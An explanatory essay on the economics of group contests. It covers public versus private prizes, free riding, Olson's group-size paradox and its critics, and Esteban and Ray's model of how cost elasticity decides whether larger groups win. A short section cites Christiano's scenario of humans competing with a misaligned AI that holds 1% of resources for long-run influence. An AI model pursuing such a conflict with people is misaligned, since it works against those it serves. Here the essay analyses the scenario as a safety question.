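# Public and private prizes in group contests, and whether human survival is a public prize

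## Groups competing for a prize: terms and basic model

A group contest is a competition in which members of rival groups each choose how much costly effort to make, and a group's chance of winning depends on its total effort relative to its rivals'. *Behavior in Group Contests* (Sheremeta, 2015), a review of laboratory experiments, gives wars between countries, party politics, team bonuses inside firms and team sports as examples. Economists and political scientists have long disagreed about whether larger groups have an advantage. A larger group has more people to contribute, but its members also have more reason to leave the work to one another, and each may get a smaller share of the winnings. Whether size helps depends largely on what the groups are competing for.

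The members of a winning group divide a private prize (economists also call it rival), so each gets less as the group grows. A public prize is one that every member enjoys in full, whatever the group's size. For example, if the people of a province fight the central government for an oil field and win, they divide the revenue, and each person in a province of two million gets half of what he or she would get in a province of one million. If they instead win freedom from arrest without trial, everyone in the province has that freedom in full, however many people live there. Mayoral and Ray (2022) base their study of ethnic conflict, *Groups in conflict*, on this distinction, with oil as the private prize and political and civil rights as the public one.

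A prize can be public or private whether or not it is money. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, point out that a 10% import tariff is worth the same to each domestic producer however many there are, so it is a public prize even though it comes in cash. Water rights are not cash, but they are a private prize because the farmers who win them have to divide them up.

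### Public within the group

A prize in a group contest is public if it is non-rivalrous among the winners, meaning that one winner's use leaves as much for the rest. Economists normally use "public" in a wider sense. Under the standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, a public good is non-rivalrous for everybody and also non-excludable, so that nobody can keep others from using it. National defence is the usual example. Esteban and Ray state that both "public" and "private" are relative to the group, so outsiders may get nothing from a public prize and may even suffer from it. One of their examples is the establishment of a dominant Hindu state.

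Mayoral and Ray compare such a prize to a club good, which many people can enjoy together but from which others can be excluded, such as a theatre performance. Baik and Lee (2025), in *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, use the more exact term "group-specific". A global public good, by contrast, benefits everybody everywhere, including people who did nothing to provide it.

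### Free riding

Free riding means leaving the effort to fellow members while sharing the benefit of a win. According to Cullity's *The Free Rider Problem*, the temptation arises when what each member gets depends mainly on what the others contribute, a member probably gives up more by contributing than they get back from it, and one person's choice has little effect on anyone else's. A member in this position can reason that the benefit will come anyway if the others do the work, and that one more person's effort will not produce it if they don't.

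People can have an incentive to free ride even when the prize is not public. Cullity's counterexample is tax-funded health care. An hour a doctor spends on one patient is unavailable to others, and a hospital could turn away people who had not paid, yet taxpayers still have an incentive to evade the taxes that fund it. So the members of a group fighting for oil face two separate problems: each is tempted to let others do the fighting, and each member's share shrinks as the group grows. Making the prize public stops the shares from shrinking but does not remove the temptation.

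### The model

Esteban and Ray's model puts these pieces together. A group has N identical members. Each makes an effort a, which may stand for hours or for money, and the group's effort is the sum of its members' efforts, or Na when they all do the same. Write A for the effort of all groups together. The group's chance of winning, p, is its share of that total:

p = Na / A

A group that supplies 40 of every 100 units of effort has a 40% chance of winning the prize. Debraj Ray's textbook chapter *Conflict and Development* credits the tradition of such formulas to economist Gordon Tullock, who wrote in 1980 about competition for political favours.

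If the group wins, each member receives a benefit w; if it loses, each receives nothing. The payoff from losing is set to zero by convention, so w is the difference between winning and losing and excludes anything people would get whichever group won. Effort a reduces a member's payoff by v(a), so the member's expected payoff is pw − v(a).

For a purely public prize, w is the same in a group of ten and a group of ten million. For a purely private prize worth M in all, w is M/N. Most real prizes lie somewhere between. A movement for regional autonomy may want both the feeling of independence and the mines. Esteban and Ray therefore let the prize have a public part P and a private part M, and weight them by a degree of publicness λ (lambda), which runs from 0 for a wholly private prize to 1 for a wholly public one:

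w = λP + (1 − λ)M / N

Suppose that λ is one half, P is 100 and M is 10,000. Each member of a winning group of 100 gets 50 from the public part of the prize and 50 from the private part. In a winning group of 900, each member still gets 50 from the public part but less than 6 from the private part. The public part is therefore half of what a member receives in the smaller group and nine tenths in the larger one, although the prize is the same. The public part's share of what a member receives is called the perceived publicness of the prize, θ (theta), and it rises with group size whenever the prize has both public and private parts.

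Each member takes everyone else's effort as given and adds effort until the next unit would cost as much as it brings in. Suppose again that the group supplies 40 units out of 100. One more unit makes it 41 out of 101, and the chance of winning goes from 40% to about 40.6%. In symbols the gain from a small extra unit is (1 − p)/A, here 0.6/100. The factor 1 − p is there because the extra unit swells the total as well as the group's part of it, so further effort does little for a group that already supplies nearly all the effort there is. Multiplying by w gives the value of the unit to the member who supplies it. The member's best effort is the one at which this value equals the marginal cost, v′(a), which is the cost of one more unit:

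(1 − p)w / A = v′(a)

If w is 1,000, the extra unit is worth 6 to the member, who stops when another would cost more than that. But every other member also gains 6 from it, so in a group of 20 the unit is worth 120 altogether. Free riding arises in the model because each member ignores the 114 that goes to the others, even if nobody is lazy or dishonest.

A united group is one that sets its members' efforts to maximise their total payoff. It therefore takes the whole 120 into account, and the condition becomes N(1 − p)w/A = v′(a). Mayoral and Ray model both sides of their conflicts as united groups, in which a leader requires the same effort from everyone and nobody free rides. They remark that individuals could instead decide for themselves, provided that each gives at least some weight to fellow members' gains.

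An equilibrium is a set of efforts at which the condition holds for every member of every group. To find it, Esteban and Ray use the fact that members of the same group all make the same effort, so a equals pA/N. Substituting this into the condition leaves only p, A and N for a given prize and cost function. For any given A, the left side falls and the right side rises as p increases, so exactly one value of p satisfies the condition for each group. A larger A lowers all these values, and the groups' chances add up to 1 at only one A. There is therefore always exactly one equilibrium.

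### How fast the cost of effort rises

The important feature of the shape of v(a) is how quickly marginal cost, v′(a), rises with effort. Economists measure this by an elasticity, α (alpha), the percentage rise in marginal cost when effort rises by 1%. Formally, α = a·v″(a)/v′(a), where v″(a) is the rate at which marginal cost rises.

If every hour of effort costs 10, costs are linear and α is 0. If v(a) = a², costs are quadratic and marginal cost is 2a, so doubling effort doubles marginal cost and α is 1. If v(a) = a³, doubling effort quadruples marginal cost and α is 2. In general, if v(a) = a^(1+α), marginal cost has elasticity α at every level of effort.

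Which of these shapes is realistic depends on what people contribute. Esteban and Ray note that costs are linear for a lobbying firm that can borrow without limit at a fixed interest rate, but they think this case is unusual. Lenders set limits, and people who pay from their own pockets give up increasingly valuable spending as they contribute more. Time is even more limited, since a day has only 24 hours, and each additional hour is harder to give up. Groups of poor people rely more on time and have worse access to credit, so Esteban and Ray expect marginal cost to rise faster for them than for the rich. Their main theorem, on whether larger groups are more likely to win, depends on α.

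When costs are exactly linear, the condition for optimal effort determines the group's total effort but not how members divide it. Sheremeta notes that all members but one may contribute nothing.

Other papers change almost every part of this model. Adding up members' efforts suits a petition drive or a war of attrition. It is less suited to a research race, where the best single performer may decide the outcome, or the defence of a dyke, where the weakest stretch does. *Entry and disclosure in group contests* (2025) takes the best-performer case, keeps each player's valuation of the prize private, and lets players choose whether to enter. Baik and Lee allow members to sabotage their own group, which makes sense when some of them would rather not win. In their equilibrium without sabotage, only the member who values the prize most makes any effort. Sheremeta's general version adds a parameter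 for how sharply the chance of winning responds to effort. At one extreme, the group with the greater effort is certain to win. At another value, the contest is the lottery described above, in which a group that makes 40% of the total effort has a 40% chance of winning.

### Winning, gaining and choosing to fight

The claim that size helps a group can mean several things, and people often switch between them when arguing about it. It can mean that larger groups are more likely to win, which concerns p. It can mean that members of larger groups end up better off, which concerns pw − v(a). Or it can mean that larger groups are readier to start or join a fight, which depends on how pw − v(a) compares with what the members would have had in peace.

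The group more likely to win can be the one whose members expect less from the contest, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 people and 100 people contest a sum of one million, which the winners will split equally, and the large group has a 70% chance of winning. Before costs, each member of the large group expects 700 (a 70% chance of 1,000), while each member of the small group expects 3,000 (a 30% chance of 10,000). If the alternative is a peaceful split among all 1,100 people, at about 909 each, the large group would rather not fight even if fighting cost nothing. The small group would gain by fighting as long as its effort cost each member less than about 2,090. The example assumes the chances of winning, which a model has to derive, but the probability p alone cannot determine how much each member expects or whether a group would rather fight than split the prize peacefully.

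Mancur Olson claimed that larger groups are less successful at furthering their members' shared interests. This claim, which Esteban and Ray call the group-size paradox, can be read in more than one of these ways. Esteban and Ray treat it mainly as a claim about winning, then consider members' payoffs as a separate notion of effectiveness. In their paper, "larger groups are likelier to win" can mean that larger groups are likelier to win than smaller ones in the same contest, or that a group becomes likelier to win when it gains members and every other group adjusts its effort in response. Mayoral and Ray study the decision to fight. In their model, a group challenges a peaceful division when its expected payoff from conflict exceeds its members' average payoff under that division.

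### Why the question comes up for AI

Writers on AI safety have asked a similar question about people and misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals in conflict with what people want. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagined people holding 99% of the world's resources and a misaligned AI holding 1%, and asked whether people would keep 99% of the influence over the long-run future. The argument that they would comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, a post about games in which players divide a fixed total under rules that treat them all alike. If the 99% is split into 99 blocs, each the size of the AI's 1%, and each bloc copies the AI's strategy, then by symmetry each bloc can expect as much as the AI gets, and the 99 blocs together can expect 99%. The argument assumes that every bloc follows its strategy. Actual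 people would each decide how much to give up for their side, as the members of any group contest do, and the prize might also be of a different kind. Taylor's players divide a fixed total, much as the winners of an oil field divide its revenue, but surviving a conflict with misaligned AI is not obviously less of a prize for one person because others survive too.

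## The view that small groups win unless the prize is public

The best-known case for small groups comes from the American economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that because people mostly act out of self-interest, the members of a large group will not work for their common goal unless somebody forces them to or rewards them separately for helping. He was attacking a belief he found throughout the social sciences, that people who share an interest will act together to further it, just as one person acts on his own interest.

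The economist Vilfredo Pareto had made a similar argument about tariffs in his *Manuel d'économie politique*, which the encyclopedia article *Pareto, Vilfredo* dates to 1909. He imagined a measure that takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives the thousand francs to one person, in a passage that Esteban and Ray quote from a later edition. Pareto expected the one person to fight hard for the measure and the thousand to resist weakly, so it would probably pass. He thought protectionists got their way so easily for this reason, since a tariff brings a few producers a great deal and costs each of many consumers a little.

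### Olson's argument

Olson's main example is an industry of many small producers who all want a tariff. To get it they need a lobby, which requires money, publicists, organisers and some of the producers' own time. If the lobby succeeds, every producer can sell at a higher price, including those who gave nothing. One producer's contribution makes no noticeable difference, so a rational producer doesn't contribute. Olson compares this to restricting output. All the firms would earn more if all of them produced less, but a firm that cuts back alone loses sales and hardly raises the price.

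Olson considers two replies. The first is that a producer might keep paying because he fears that if he stops, the others will stop too and the lobby will collapse. Olson answers that in a large organisation one lost subscription adds almost nothing to anyone else's burden, so the others have no reason to stop. The second reply is that people support organisations out of loyalty or conviction. Olson tests this on the national state, which can call on patriotism and a common culture and provides law and order that everyone needs. He points out that no major state in modern history has been able to fund itself through voluntary contributions. This is good evidence that free riding is a serious problem in large groups, but weaker evidence about the effect of size, because it does not compare large states with small ones.

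Olson also argues that a member will provide a shared benefit alone if his share of the group's total gain is worth more than the whole cost. Suppose a campaign costs 150 and would bring the group 1,000. In a group of five equal members, each gains 200, so any one of them would pay for it all if nobody else did. In a group of ten, each gains 100 and nobody would pay alone, though two members could profitably split the cost. Olson regards the outcome in such a group as indeterminate, because each member's decision affects the others enough for them to react to it. In a group of a thousand, each gains 1, so more than 150 people would have to split the cost for each to gain more than he paid. Olson expects a group of this size not to provide the benefit unless its members are coerced or separately rewarded.

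Even a small group will usually provide too little of a collective good. The member with the most at stake stops contributing when his share of the gain from another unit no longer covers its cost, and the others, who have less at stake, then have no reason to add more. Olson described this as a tendency for the small to exploit the great, and suggested it might explain why large countries seem to bear a disproportionate share of the burden in NATO and the United Nations.

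Olson concluded that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests." This could mean that a larger group falls further short of what would be best for its members, or that it achieves less in absolute terms. He believed both, but later work supports the first much better than the second.

### Two effects of size

The campaign example keeps the group's total gain at 1,000 while the group grows, which is reasonable if the members will divide a fixed sum. But if the campaign is for a tariff worth 200 to each producer, the total gain is 1,000 with five producers and 200,000 with a thousand. The total grows as fast as each producer's fraction of it shrinks, so any one of the thousand would still pay 150 to get 200. Olson remarked in a footnote that he could have made his point from the individual's costs and benefits alone, but that this would divert attention from group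 size. For a public prize, those costs and benefits do not depend on group size.

Esteban and Ray accordingly separate two reasons why members of large groups might hold back. One person's shirking is less perceptible in a large group, and if the prize is at all private, each member's share of it is smaller. The contest model shows how much damage each of these does. Suppose that costs are linear, so that every unit of effort costs c. A member then adds effort until (1 − p)w/A = c, where p is the group's chance of winning, w is what the member gets from a win, and A is the effort of all groups together. With only two groups, a large one (L) and a small one (S), one group's chance of losing is the other's chance of winning. The two conditions are therefore

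p_S · w_L / A = c and p_L · w_S / A = c

and dividing one by the other gives

p_L / p_S = w_L / w_S

The odds equal the ratio of what one member of each group stands to gain. Group size affects the odds only by changing w.

If the prize is private and worth M, each of a group's N members values winning at w = M/N, and the group's odds of winning are inversely proportional to its size. A group of 99 competing against a single person has odds of 1 to 99, or a 1% chance of winning. With a prize of 990 and a cost of 1 per unit of effort, the single person supplies about 9.8 units and the 99 together supply about 0.1. If the prize is public and worth 990 to everybody, both sides supply 247.5 units and each has an even chance. The members of the large group are better off than their opponent because they share the effort. If they divide it equally, each expects 492.5 after costs, while the single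 person expects 247.5.

Making the prize public raises the large group's chance of winning from 1% to 50%. Uniting the 99 so that nobody free rides would do the same for a private prize, because a united group would act on the whole 990. The large group would need both a public prize and unity to win 99% of the time. Under linear costs, a public prize alone can raise a large group's chance to 50% at most. A mixed prize falls in between. With the prize from the earlier example, half of it a public part worth 100 and half a private part worth 10,000, a group of 900 would beat a group of 100 about 36% of the time, compared with 10% if the prize were wholly private.

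Pareto's thousand consumers each have one franc at stake against an opponent with a thousand, so they would win about one contest in a thousand. Their odds would not change if another thousand consumers joined them and also stood to lose a franc each. The odds would halve only if the original loss of a thousand francs were spread over two thousand people. Pareto's example is therefore about how much each person has at stake, which need not be small in a large group.

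With three or more groups and a private prize, a large group may make no effort. Sánchez-Pagés (2007), in *Endogenous Coalition Formation in Contests*, shows that with linear costs, every group that makes an effort must be smaller than the two smallest groups combined. If groups of 10, 20 and 40 compete to divide a sum, the group of 40 stays out. The other two compete so hard that another unit of effort would cost a member of the largest group more than it is worth to them, since they would receive only a fortieth of the prize. Sánchez-Pagés also considers winners who then fight one another over the prize. If they do not cooperate, each of N winners can expect only 1/N² of the prize after the costs of the second fight, and the group of 99 would have odds of 1 to 9,801 against a single opponent.

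### When members value a public prize differently

The even odds for a public prize depend on everyone valuing it equally. Kyung Hwan Baik dropped this assumption in *Effort Levels in Contests* (1993) and showed that under linear costs, only the members who value the prize most contribute anything. A unit of effort costs every member c but is worth (1 − p)w/A, which is greater for those with a higher w. Those who value the prize most add effort until the next unit is worth exactly c to them. At that point, even a first unit from anyone else would be worth less than c to that member.

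A group is then as strong as the member who values victory most. Suppose one person in a group of a thousand values victory at 500 and the other 999 value it at 400 each. The group has an even chance against a single opponent who values victory at 500, the same chance that the first person would have alone. This is an extreme form of what Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small, since one person makes all the effort.

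Size can still help, because a larger group is more likely to contain someone who values the prize highly. If valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the highest averages 50 in a group of one, 90 in a group of nine and 99 in a group of 99. Most of the advantage comes from the first few members. The advantage would be larger, and would keep growing with group size for longer, if a few people in the population cared far more than the rest.

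### Chamberlin's correction

In *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size* (1974), the political scientist John Chamberlin argued that Olson had treated his two claims as one. Chamberlin kept Olson's framework, in which each member decides how much to buy of something the whole group will share. He did not dispute that larger groups fall further short of the best amount, but he showed that they need not provide less, and that they generally provide more when the good is public.

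The total a group gives depends on how a member reacts when the others give one more unit. For what Chamberlin calls an inferior collective good, the member gives at least one unit less, so the total stays the same or falls. For a normal good, the member cuts back by less than one unit, so the total rises. For a superior good, the member gives more. Chamberlin set superior goods aside because they imply implausible behaviour, such as a group spending everything it has on the shared good. Olson had in effect assumed that members cut back by exactly one unit, which leaves the total unchanged.

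People who pay out of a limited income may plausibly cut back by less than others give. A gift from others leaves a member better off, and most people who become better off want somewhat more of everything, including the shared good. Chamberlin called this the income effect. He also described an opposing congestion effect, which lowers the benefit as more people share the good.

An invented example shows both. Each member has 100 to divide between private spending and a shared good, and chooses the division that maximizes the product of their private spending and the total amount of the shared good. Each member therefore gives half a unit less for every unit the others give. In the last column, the good is slightly crowded, so having ten times as many users reduces what each gets from a given total by about a fifth. With these preferences, crowding does not change how much anyone gives.

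| Members | Each gives | Total given | Best total for the group | What each enjoys if slightly crowded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 200 | 70 |
| 9 | 10 | 90 | 450 | 72 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 | 4,950 | 63 |
| 999,999 | 0.0001 | 100 | 50 million | 25 |

As the group grows, each member's gift falls towards zero, but the total rises from 50 towards 100. Olson was right that free riding worsens with size and that the total falls further short of the best total, but the large group still gets more of the good than the small one. *Group Size, Group Homogeneity, and the Aggregate Provision* (McGuire, 1974) reached the same conclusion for a pure public good. *Group Size and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) reported laboratory experiments in which groups of 40 and 100 provided a public good more efficiently than groups of 4 and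 10.

In Chamberlin's model, group members have no opponent, and their contributions provide the good directly. In a group contest, contributions only improve the group's chance of getting the good, and a rival group can respond. Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg (1990) and Riaz, Shogren and Johnson (1995) later studied contests for public prizes. According to Nitzan and Ueda's *Prize Sharing in Collective Contests*, both papers concluded that a larger group is at least as likely to win as a smaller one. The two groups are equally likely to win when costs are linear. Esteban and Ray show that linear costs produce exactly the reaction Olson assumed, in which a member withdraws one unit of effort for each unit that fellow members add. If marginal cost rises with effort, the member withdraws less, and a larger group is then more likely than a smaller rival to win a public prize.

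### Oliver and Marwell on who bears the cost

Chamberlin's argument did not reach everybody. In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), the sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell complained that many of their colleagues still believed that larger groups were less likely to act. They argued that the effect of size depends on whether providing a good to more people costs more for those who act. A tax loophole for a thousand companies may cost taxpayers far more than a loophole for one, but lobbying for it need not cost more.

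Oliver and Marwell had to construct an unusual example to get Olson's result. A university requires all computer terminals to stand in public rooms, and a researcher considers buying one for $500 out of her grant. In a department of ten, the terminal improves her access by a tenth, so she would buy it only if full access were worth more than $5,000 to her. In a department of a hundred, it improves her access by only a hundredth, so full access would have to be worth more than $50,000. Oliver and Marwell accept Olson's logic here, but they think such cases are rare, because when sharing uses up a good, people can usually exclude others from it.

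Their example of the opposite case was software they had bought for their research. Other people's use of it took nothing away from them, so the number of other users had no bearing on whether to buy it. A larger group then has an advantage because it has more potential buyers. If one person in a hundred is able and willing to pay for a shared network connection, a site with ten users has about a 10% chance of containing such a person. A site with a hundred users has about a 60% chance, and one with a thousand is almost certain to have one.

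When members differ in what they will give, a larger group may need fewer contributors. Oliver and Marwell consider a $125 purchase in groups whose members would give $5 on average. If everybody would give exactly $5, it takes 25 people. If the amounts vary moderately around $5, the 20 most generous members of a group of 100 can cover the cost. A group of 1,000 needs 17 contributors, and a group of 10,000 needs only 16, because larger groups contain more unusually generous people. The calculation leaves out the work of finding and organising those contributors.

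Oliver and Marwell also cite field evidence. A study of riots in American cities in the 1960s found that the size of the Black population was the best predictor of disorder, and a study of campuses found that the number of students was the best predictor of demonstrations. These findings count against the view that large groups do nothing, but they don't show that larger groups were more likely to get what they wanted. A large population can also produce more protests even if each member is much less likely to take part.

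### What remains of Olson's case

Much of Olson's argument still holds. In the standard models, the shortfall from the best amount grows with group size, and a little crowding is enough to restore his stronger claim in very large groups. In the table, a slightly crowded good is worth most to each member in a group of nine, and a group of a million ends up with half as much as one person would have provided alone. Very few benefits are completely free of crowding, and a prize must be almost free of it before a group of millions can rely on the prize being public.

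The correction fits his main examples least well. The income effect depends on members feeling richer when others contribute. A firm deciding whether to spend money on a tariff campaign compares the expected profit with the cost, and when a competitor pays for part of the campaign, the firm can cut its own spending by the same amount. The assumption that Chamberlin criticised may therefore be about right for business lobbies. Like Pareto's tariff, the American sugar programme costs each consumer a little and brings a small number of growers a lot.

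Olson also anticipated part of the objection. As Oliver and Marwell note, he conceded that defining large groups as those in which no contribution is noticeable would make his claim true by definition. He restated it as the empirical hypothesis that the things large groups want tend to cost more than any one member's share of the benefit. For example, a national movement may want a new constitution, while the residents of a street may want a speed bump. Chamberlin thought large and small groups might want different kinds of goods, but he knew of no evidence on the question. If the hypothesis is right, large groups often fail because their goals are expensive. Oliver and Marwell attribute the difficulty to the high cost of public goods, not to the number of people who share them. Olson separately argued that more people are harder to organise.

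This debate produced what Esteban and Ray call the "common wisdom" that large groups do worse when the prize is private but may do better when it is public. The view probably caught on because it kept Olson's explanation of why narrow business interests do so well, while allowing for large movements that win rights or legislation for all their members. It also reduced a complicated question about costs and preferences to one feature of the prize. But it covers only wholly private and wholly public prizes, and its claim about public prizes is too strong when costs are linear, because the large group then has only an even chance of winning.

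Esteban and Ray also doubt that small groups have the advantage when the prize is private. They argue that if small groups were stronger in fights over divisible benefits, lobbies for pensions and subsidies would split into ever narrower groups, each claiming the money for itself. Lobbies more often appeal to a characteristic that many people share. Rulers have also long tried to divide their opponents, which would be a mistake if smaller groups were more effective. The second example is weaker evidence, because divided opponents may waste their strength on one another, but both are hard to explain if a private prize always puts the larger group at a disadvantage.

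## The view that the cost of effort decides

Esteban and Ray argue that a large group's chance of winning depends on how quickly effort gets harder for the person making it, and not only, as is commonly thought, on whether the winners will have to divide the prize. If effort gets harder fast enough, a large group is more likely to win than a small one even when its members will have to split the winnings. This holds even if the members are selfish and nobody forces them to contribute.

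### Many people each doing a little

Suppose a campaign needs 60 hours of work this week. One person who does all of it gives up evenings, then the weekend, then sleep, so the last hours are much harder to find than the first. Sixty people can easily do an hour each. If an effort of a costs a² to the person making it, the total cost is 3,600 for one person working alone and 60 for the sixty people together. If every hour costs 1 instead, the total cost is 60 in both cases, and the larger group has no such advantage.

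Members of a group contest decide how much effort to make by looking at the cost of one more unit. If a group doubles in size and its total effort stays the same, each member does half as much. Marginal cost then stays the same if α is 0, and falls by 29% if α is 0.5, by half if it is 1 and by three quarters if it is 2. If the prize is private, doubling the group also halves what each member stands to gain. With α at 1, the gain and the cost of another unit have both halved, so total effort doesn't change. With α at 2, another unit is worth more than it costs, so members add effort and the total rises. With α at 0.5, the gain has fallen further than the cost, so the total drops.

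Free riding does not go away. Individual effort still falls as the group grows, whatever the prize and the cost function. But members react less to one another's efforts. Esteban and Ray calculate that when fellow members add one unit, a member withdraws

1 / (1 + αA/2a)

of a unit, where a is that member's own effort and A is the effort of all groups together. This is a whole unit under linear costs, but only about a fiftieth of a unit under quadratic costs for someone who supplies 1% of all the effort.

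Kolmar and Rommeswinkel (2011), in *Technological Determinants of the Group-Size Paradox*, show that the model gives the same results if, instead of effort becoming more costly, its cost stays constant and each person's further effort counts for less. They ask whether 10,000 people demonstrating for ten hours would have the same effect on politicians as 100,000 people demonstrating for one hour. If the bigger crowd has more effect, it has the same kind of advantage as the sixty campaigners. A petition is an extreme case, since a person's second signature counts for nothing.

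### The condition for a larger group to win more often

A member's benefit from a mixed prize is w = λP + (1 − λ)M/N, so the perceived publicness of the prize is

θ = λP / w

If the group grows by 1%, the private part of what a member gets shrinks by 1% and the public part stays the same, so w falls by (1 − θ)%. If the group's total effort has not changed, each member is doing 1% less and marginal cost has fallen by α%. Members will therefore raise the total if α is greater than 1 − θ. Esteban and Ray write the condition as

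θ ≥ 1 − α

They also work out how large the effect is. Holding the effort of all groups together fixed, a group that grows by 1% increases its chance of winning p by

[α − (1 − θ)] / [α + p/(1 − p)] per cent.

For a private prize with α = 2, this is about 0.5% for a group with a 10% chance of winning and less than 0.2% for a group with an 80% chance, because extra effort helps a strong group less.

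Under Proposition 1 of the paper, the larger of any two groups in the same contest is more likely to win if α is above 1 at every level of effort, however private the prize. If α is lower, the larger group is still more likely to win, provided that members of the smaller group perceive the prize as public enough. Their θ must be at least 0.8 if α is 0.2, but only 0.1 if α is 0.9. Where α varies with effort, Esteban and Ray use its lowest value. Since θ approaches 1 as a group grows, any prize with a public part meets the condition once groups are large enough, as long as α stays above some fixed positive number.

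Proposition 2 applies the same condition to a group that gains members while its rivals stay the same size. The enlarged group's chance of winning rises, even after the rivals respond. If the total effort of all groups stayed the same, the enlarged group's chance would rise and the others' would not change, so the chances would add up to more than 1. Total effort therefore has to rise. This lowers every rival's chance, and the enlarged group gains what they lose.

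In their abstract, Esteban and Ray slightly overstate the result by writing that larger groups are more effective, however private the prize, when costs are at least as elastic as a quadratic function. Proposition 1 requires α to be more than 1, which excludes the quadratic case. If α is exactly 1 and the prize is wholly private, the larger group's smaller shares and lower marginal cost cancel out, and all groups have the same chance regardless of size. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel likewise find that the group-size paradox holds for cost functions with an exponent below 2 and fails for exponents above 2. At 2, the larger group has the advantage if any part of the prize is public.

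The model supports the maxim "divide and conquer" less than Esteban and Ray's use of it suggests. Suppose a ruler's party of 100 faces 100 opponents, with quadratic costs and a private prize. Each side has an even chance of winning. If the opponents split into two rival groups of 50, all three groups are equally strong, and the ruler's chance falls to a third. With a public prize, it falls from 50% to about 44%. Each half is weaker than the united opposition was, but together the halves make more effort relative to the ruler's party. If dividing opponents works, it must be for reasons outside the model, such as fighting between the factions.

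### The odds between two groups

When α is the same at every level of effort, the result becomes a simple formula. Let v(a) = a^(1+α), so that marginal cost is (1 + α)a^α. The condition for a member's best effort becomes

(1 − p)w / A = (1 + α)(pA/N)^α

With two groups, dividing the large one's condition by the small one's, as in the linear case, gives

(p_S · w_L) / (p_L · w_S) = (p_L · N_S / (p_S · N_L))^α

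and collecting the chances of winning on one side gives

p_L / p_S = (w_L / w_S)^(1/(1+α)) × (N_L / N_S)^(α/(1+α))

The odds depend on how much one member of each group stands to gain and on how many members each group has. As α rises from 0, group size matters more and individual gains matter less.

For 99 people against one, the formula gives the following chances for the 99:

| α | Private prize | Public prize |
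|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear costs) | 1% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 82% |
| 1 (quadratic costs) | 50% | 91% |
| 2 (cubic costs) | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 96% | 98% |

Making the prize public raises the large group's chance of winning by 49 percentage points when costs are linear, but by only about 2 when α is 5. If marginal cost rises very steeply, people make nearly the same effort whatever they stand to gain, so a group's chance of winning approaches its share of the people involved, here 99%, whether or not the winners divide the prize. When α is between 0 and 1, the 99 are favourites for a purely public prize and underdogs for a purely private one, as the common wisdom holds.

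Cheikbossian and Fayat (2018), in *Group Size, Collective Action and Complementarities in Efforts*, reach a similar formula with a different kind of intermediate prize. In their model, each winner's benefit is the value of the prize divided by N raised to a power between 0 and 1, and that power measures how rival the prize is. When members' efforts add up, the larger group is the favourite if α is greater than that power. They also find that larger groups do better when members' efforts complement one another.

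### How group size changes a mixed prize

In Cheikbossian and Fayat's model, adding 1% more members reduces each winner's benefit by the same percentage, however large the group is. In Esteban and Ray's model, that percentage gets smaller as the group grows, so the same prize can favour a small group over a medium-sized one and a very large group over both.

Suppose victory brings every member a public benefit worth 10 and the group also wins 1,000 to divide. The table shows θ for three group sizes and each group's chance of beating a group of 9.

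| Members | Worth of a win to each | θ | Chance if α = 0 | Chance if α = 0.5 | Chance if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 121.1 | 0.08 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 99 | 20.1 | 0.50 | 14% | 40% | 57% |
| 9,900 | 10.1 | 0.99 | 8% | 66% | 91% |

In any contest with these cost functions, the group with the largest value of w × N^α is the favourite. For this prize, growth always weakens a group if costs are linear and always strengthens it if they are quadratic. For costs in between, the value falls until the group has 100(1 − α)/α members, then rises. That turning point is 100 members if α is 0.5 and 900 if α is 0.1. With α at 0.5, the group of 99 is weaker than the group of 9, and the group of 9,900 is stronger than either.

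A small group can keep its advantage well past the turning point. With α at 0.5, the group of 9 is more likely to win than any rival with 10 to 1,111 members. Someone who saw only contests between groups of a dozen and groups of several hundred might reasonably conclude that Olson was right, even though the very largest groups would be more likely to win than either.

### Winning more often and gaining less

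Esteban and Ray's third proposition is about how well group members can expect to do in a contest once the cost of their effort is subtracted. If the prize is wholly public, members of larger groups can expect to do better than members of smaller ones, because they are at least as likely to win, each puts in less effort, and the prize is worth the same to them. If the prize is wholly private, members of larger groups can expect to do worse. Each still puts in less effort, and they may win more often, but these advantages never make up for the smaller share.

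Members of a large group can be likely to win a private prize and still do worse than if it were divided equally among all the contestants. When 99 people compete against a single opponent for a prize of 990, and costs are cubic, the 99 win 82% of the time. Each member expects about 8.2 after costs. The opponent wins only 18% of the time but expects about 128 after costs. An equal division among all 100 people would give each person 9.9.

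Making part of the prize public does not by itself remove the problem. In the mixed-prize example with quadratic costs, the group of 9,900 beats the group of 9 about 91% of the time, and nearly all of what its members win is public. Yet each member of the larger group can expect to win only about 9.1, compared with about 10.9 for each member of the smaller group, because a member of the smaller group gets twelve times as much from a win.

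Esteban and Ray left open how private a prize has to be for members of small groups to do better, but they showed that if any part of the prize is public, members gain from further growth once their group is large enough. Their equations can also give an approximate answer for large groups, in which each person's cost is negligible. Members of a slightly larger group in the same contest do better if θ, the public share of what a member gets, is above 1/(1 + α(1 − p)). With quadratic costs and an even chance of winning, that share has to be more than two thirds, whereas any public share makes the larger group more likely to win. A group can therefore become more likely to win as it grows while its existing members have good reason to keep newcomers out.

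### When the first unit of effort is not free

Esteban and Ray assume that v′(0) = 0, which means that a first, very small unit of effort costs next to nothing. This is true of cost functions such as a² and a³, but not of most things that people contribute. Even the first hour someone gives to a campaign in a week takes the place of something else, and the first pound donated could have bought something.

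The assumption matters most for large groups, because their members make the smallest efforts. Suppose that each unit of effort costs 1 in addition to the rising cost in the earlier examples, so that a² becomes a + a². At very low levels of effort, marginal cost is then almost constant at 1, and α is close to 0. For 99 people against one, with a prize of 990 to divide or a public prize worth 990 to everybody, the large group's chances become:

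| Cost of effort a | Private prize | Public prize |
|---|---|---|
| a² | 50% | 91% |
| a + a² | 13% | 88% |
| a³ | 82% | 96% |
| a + a³ | 35% | 94% |

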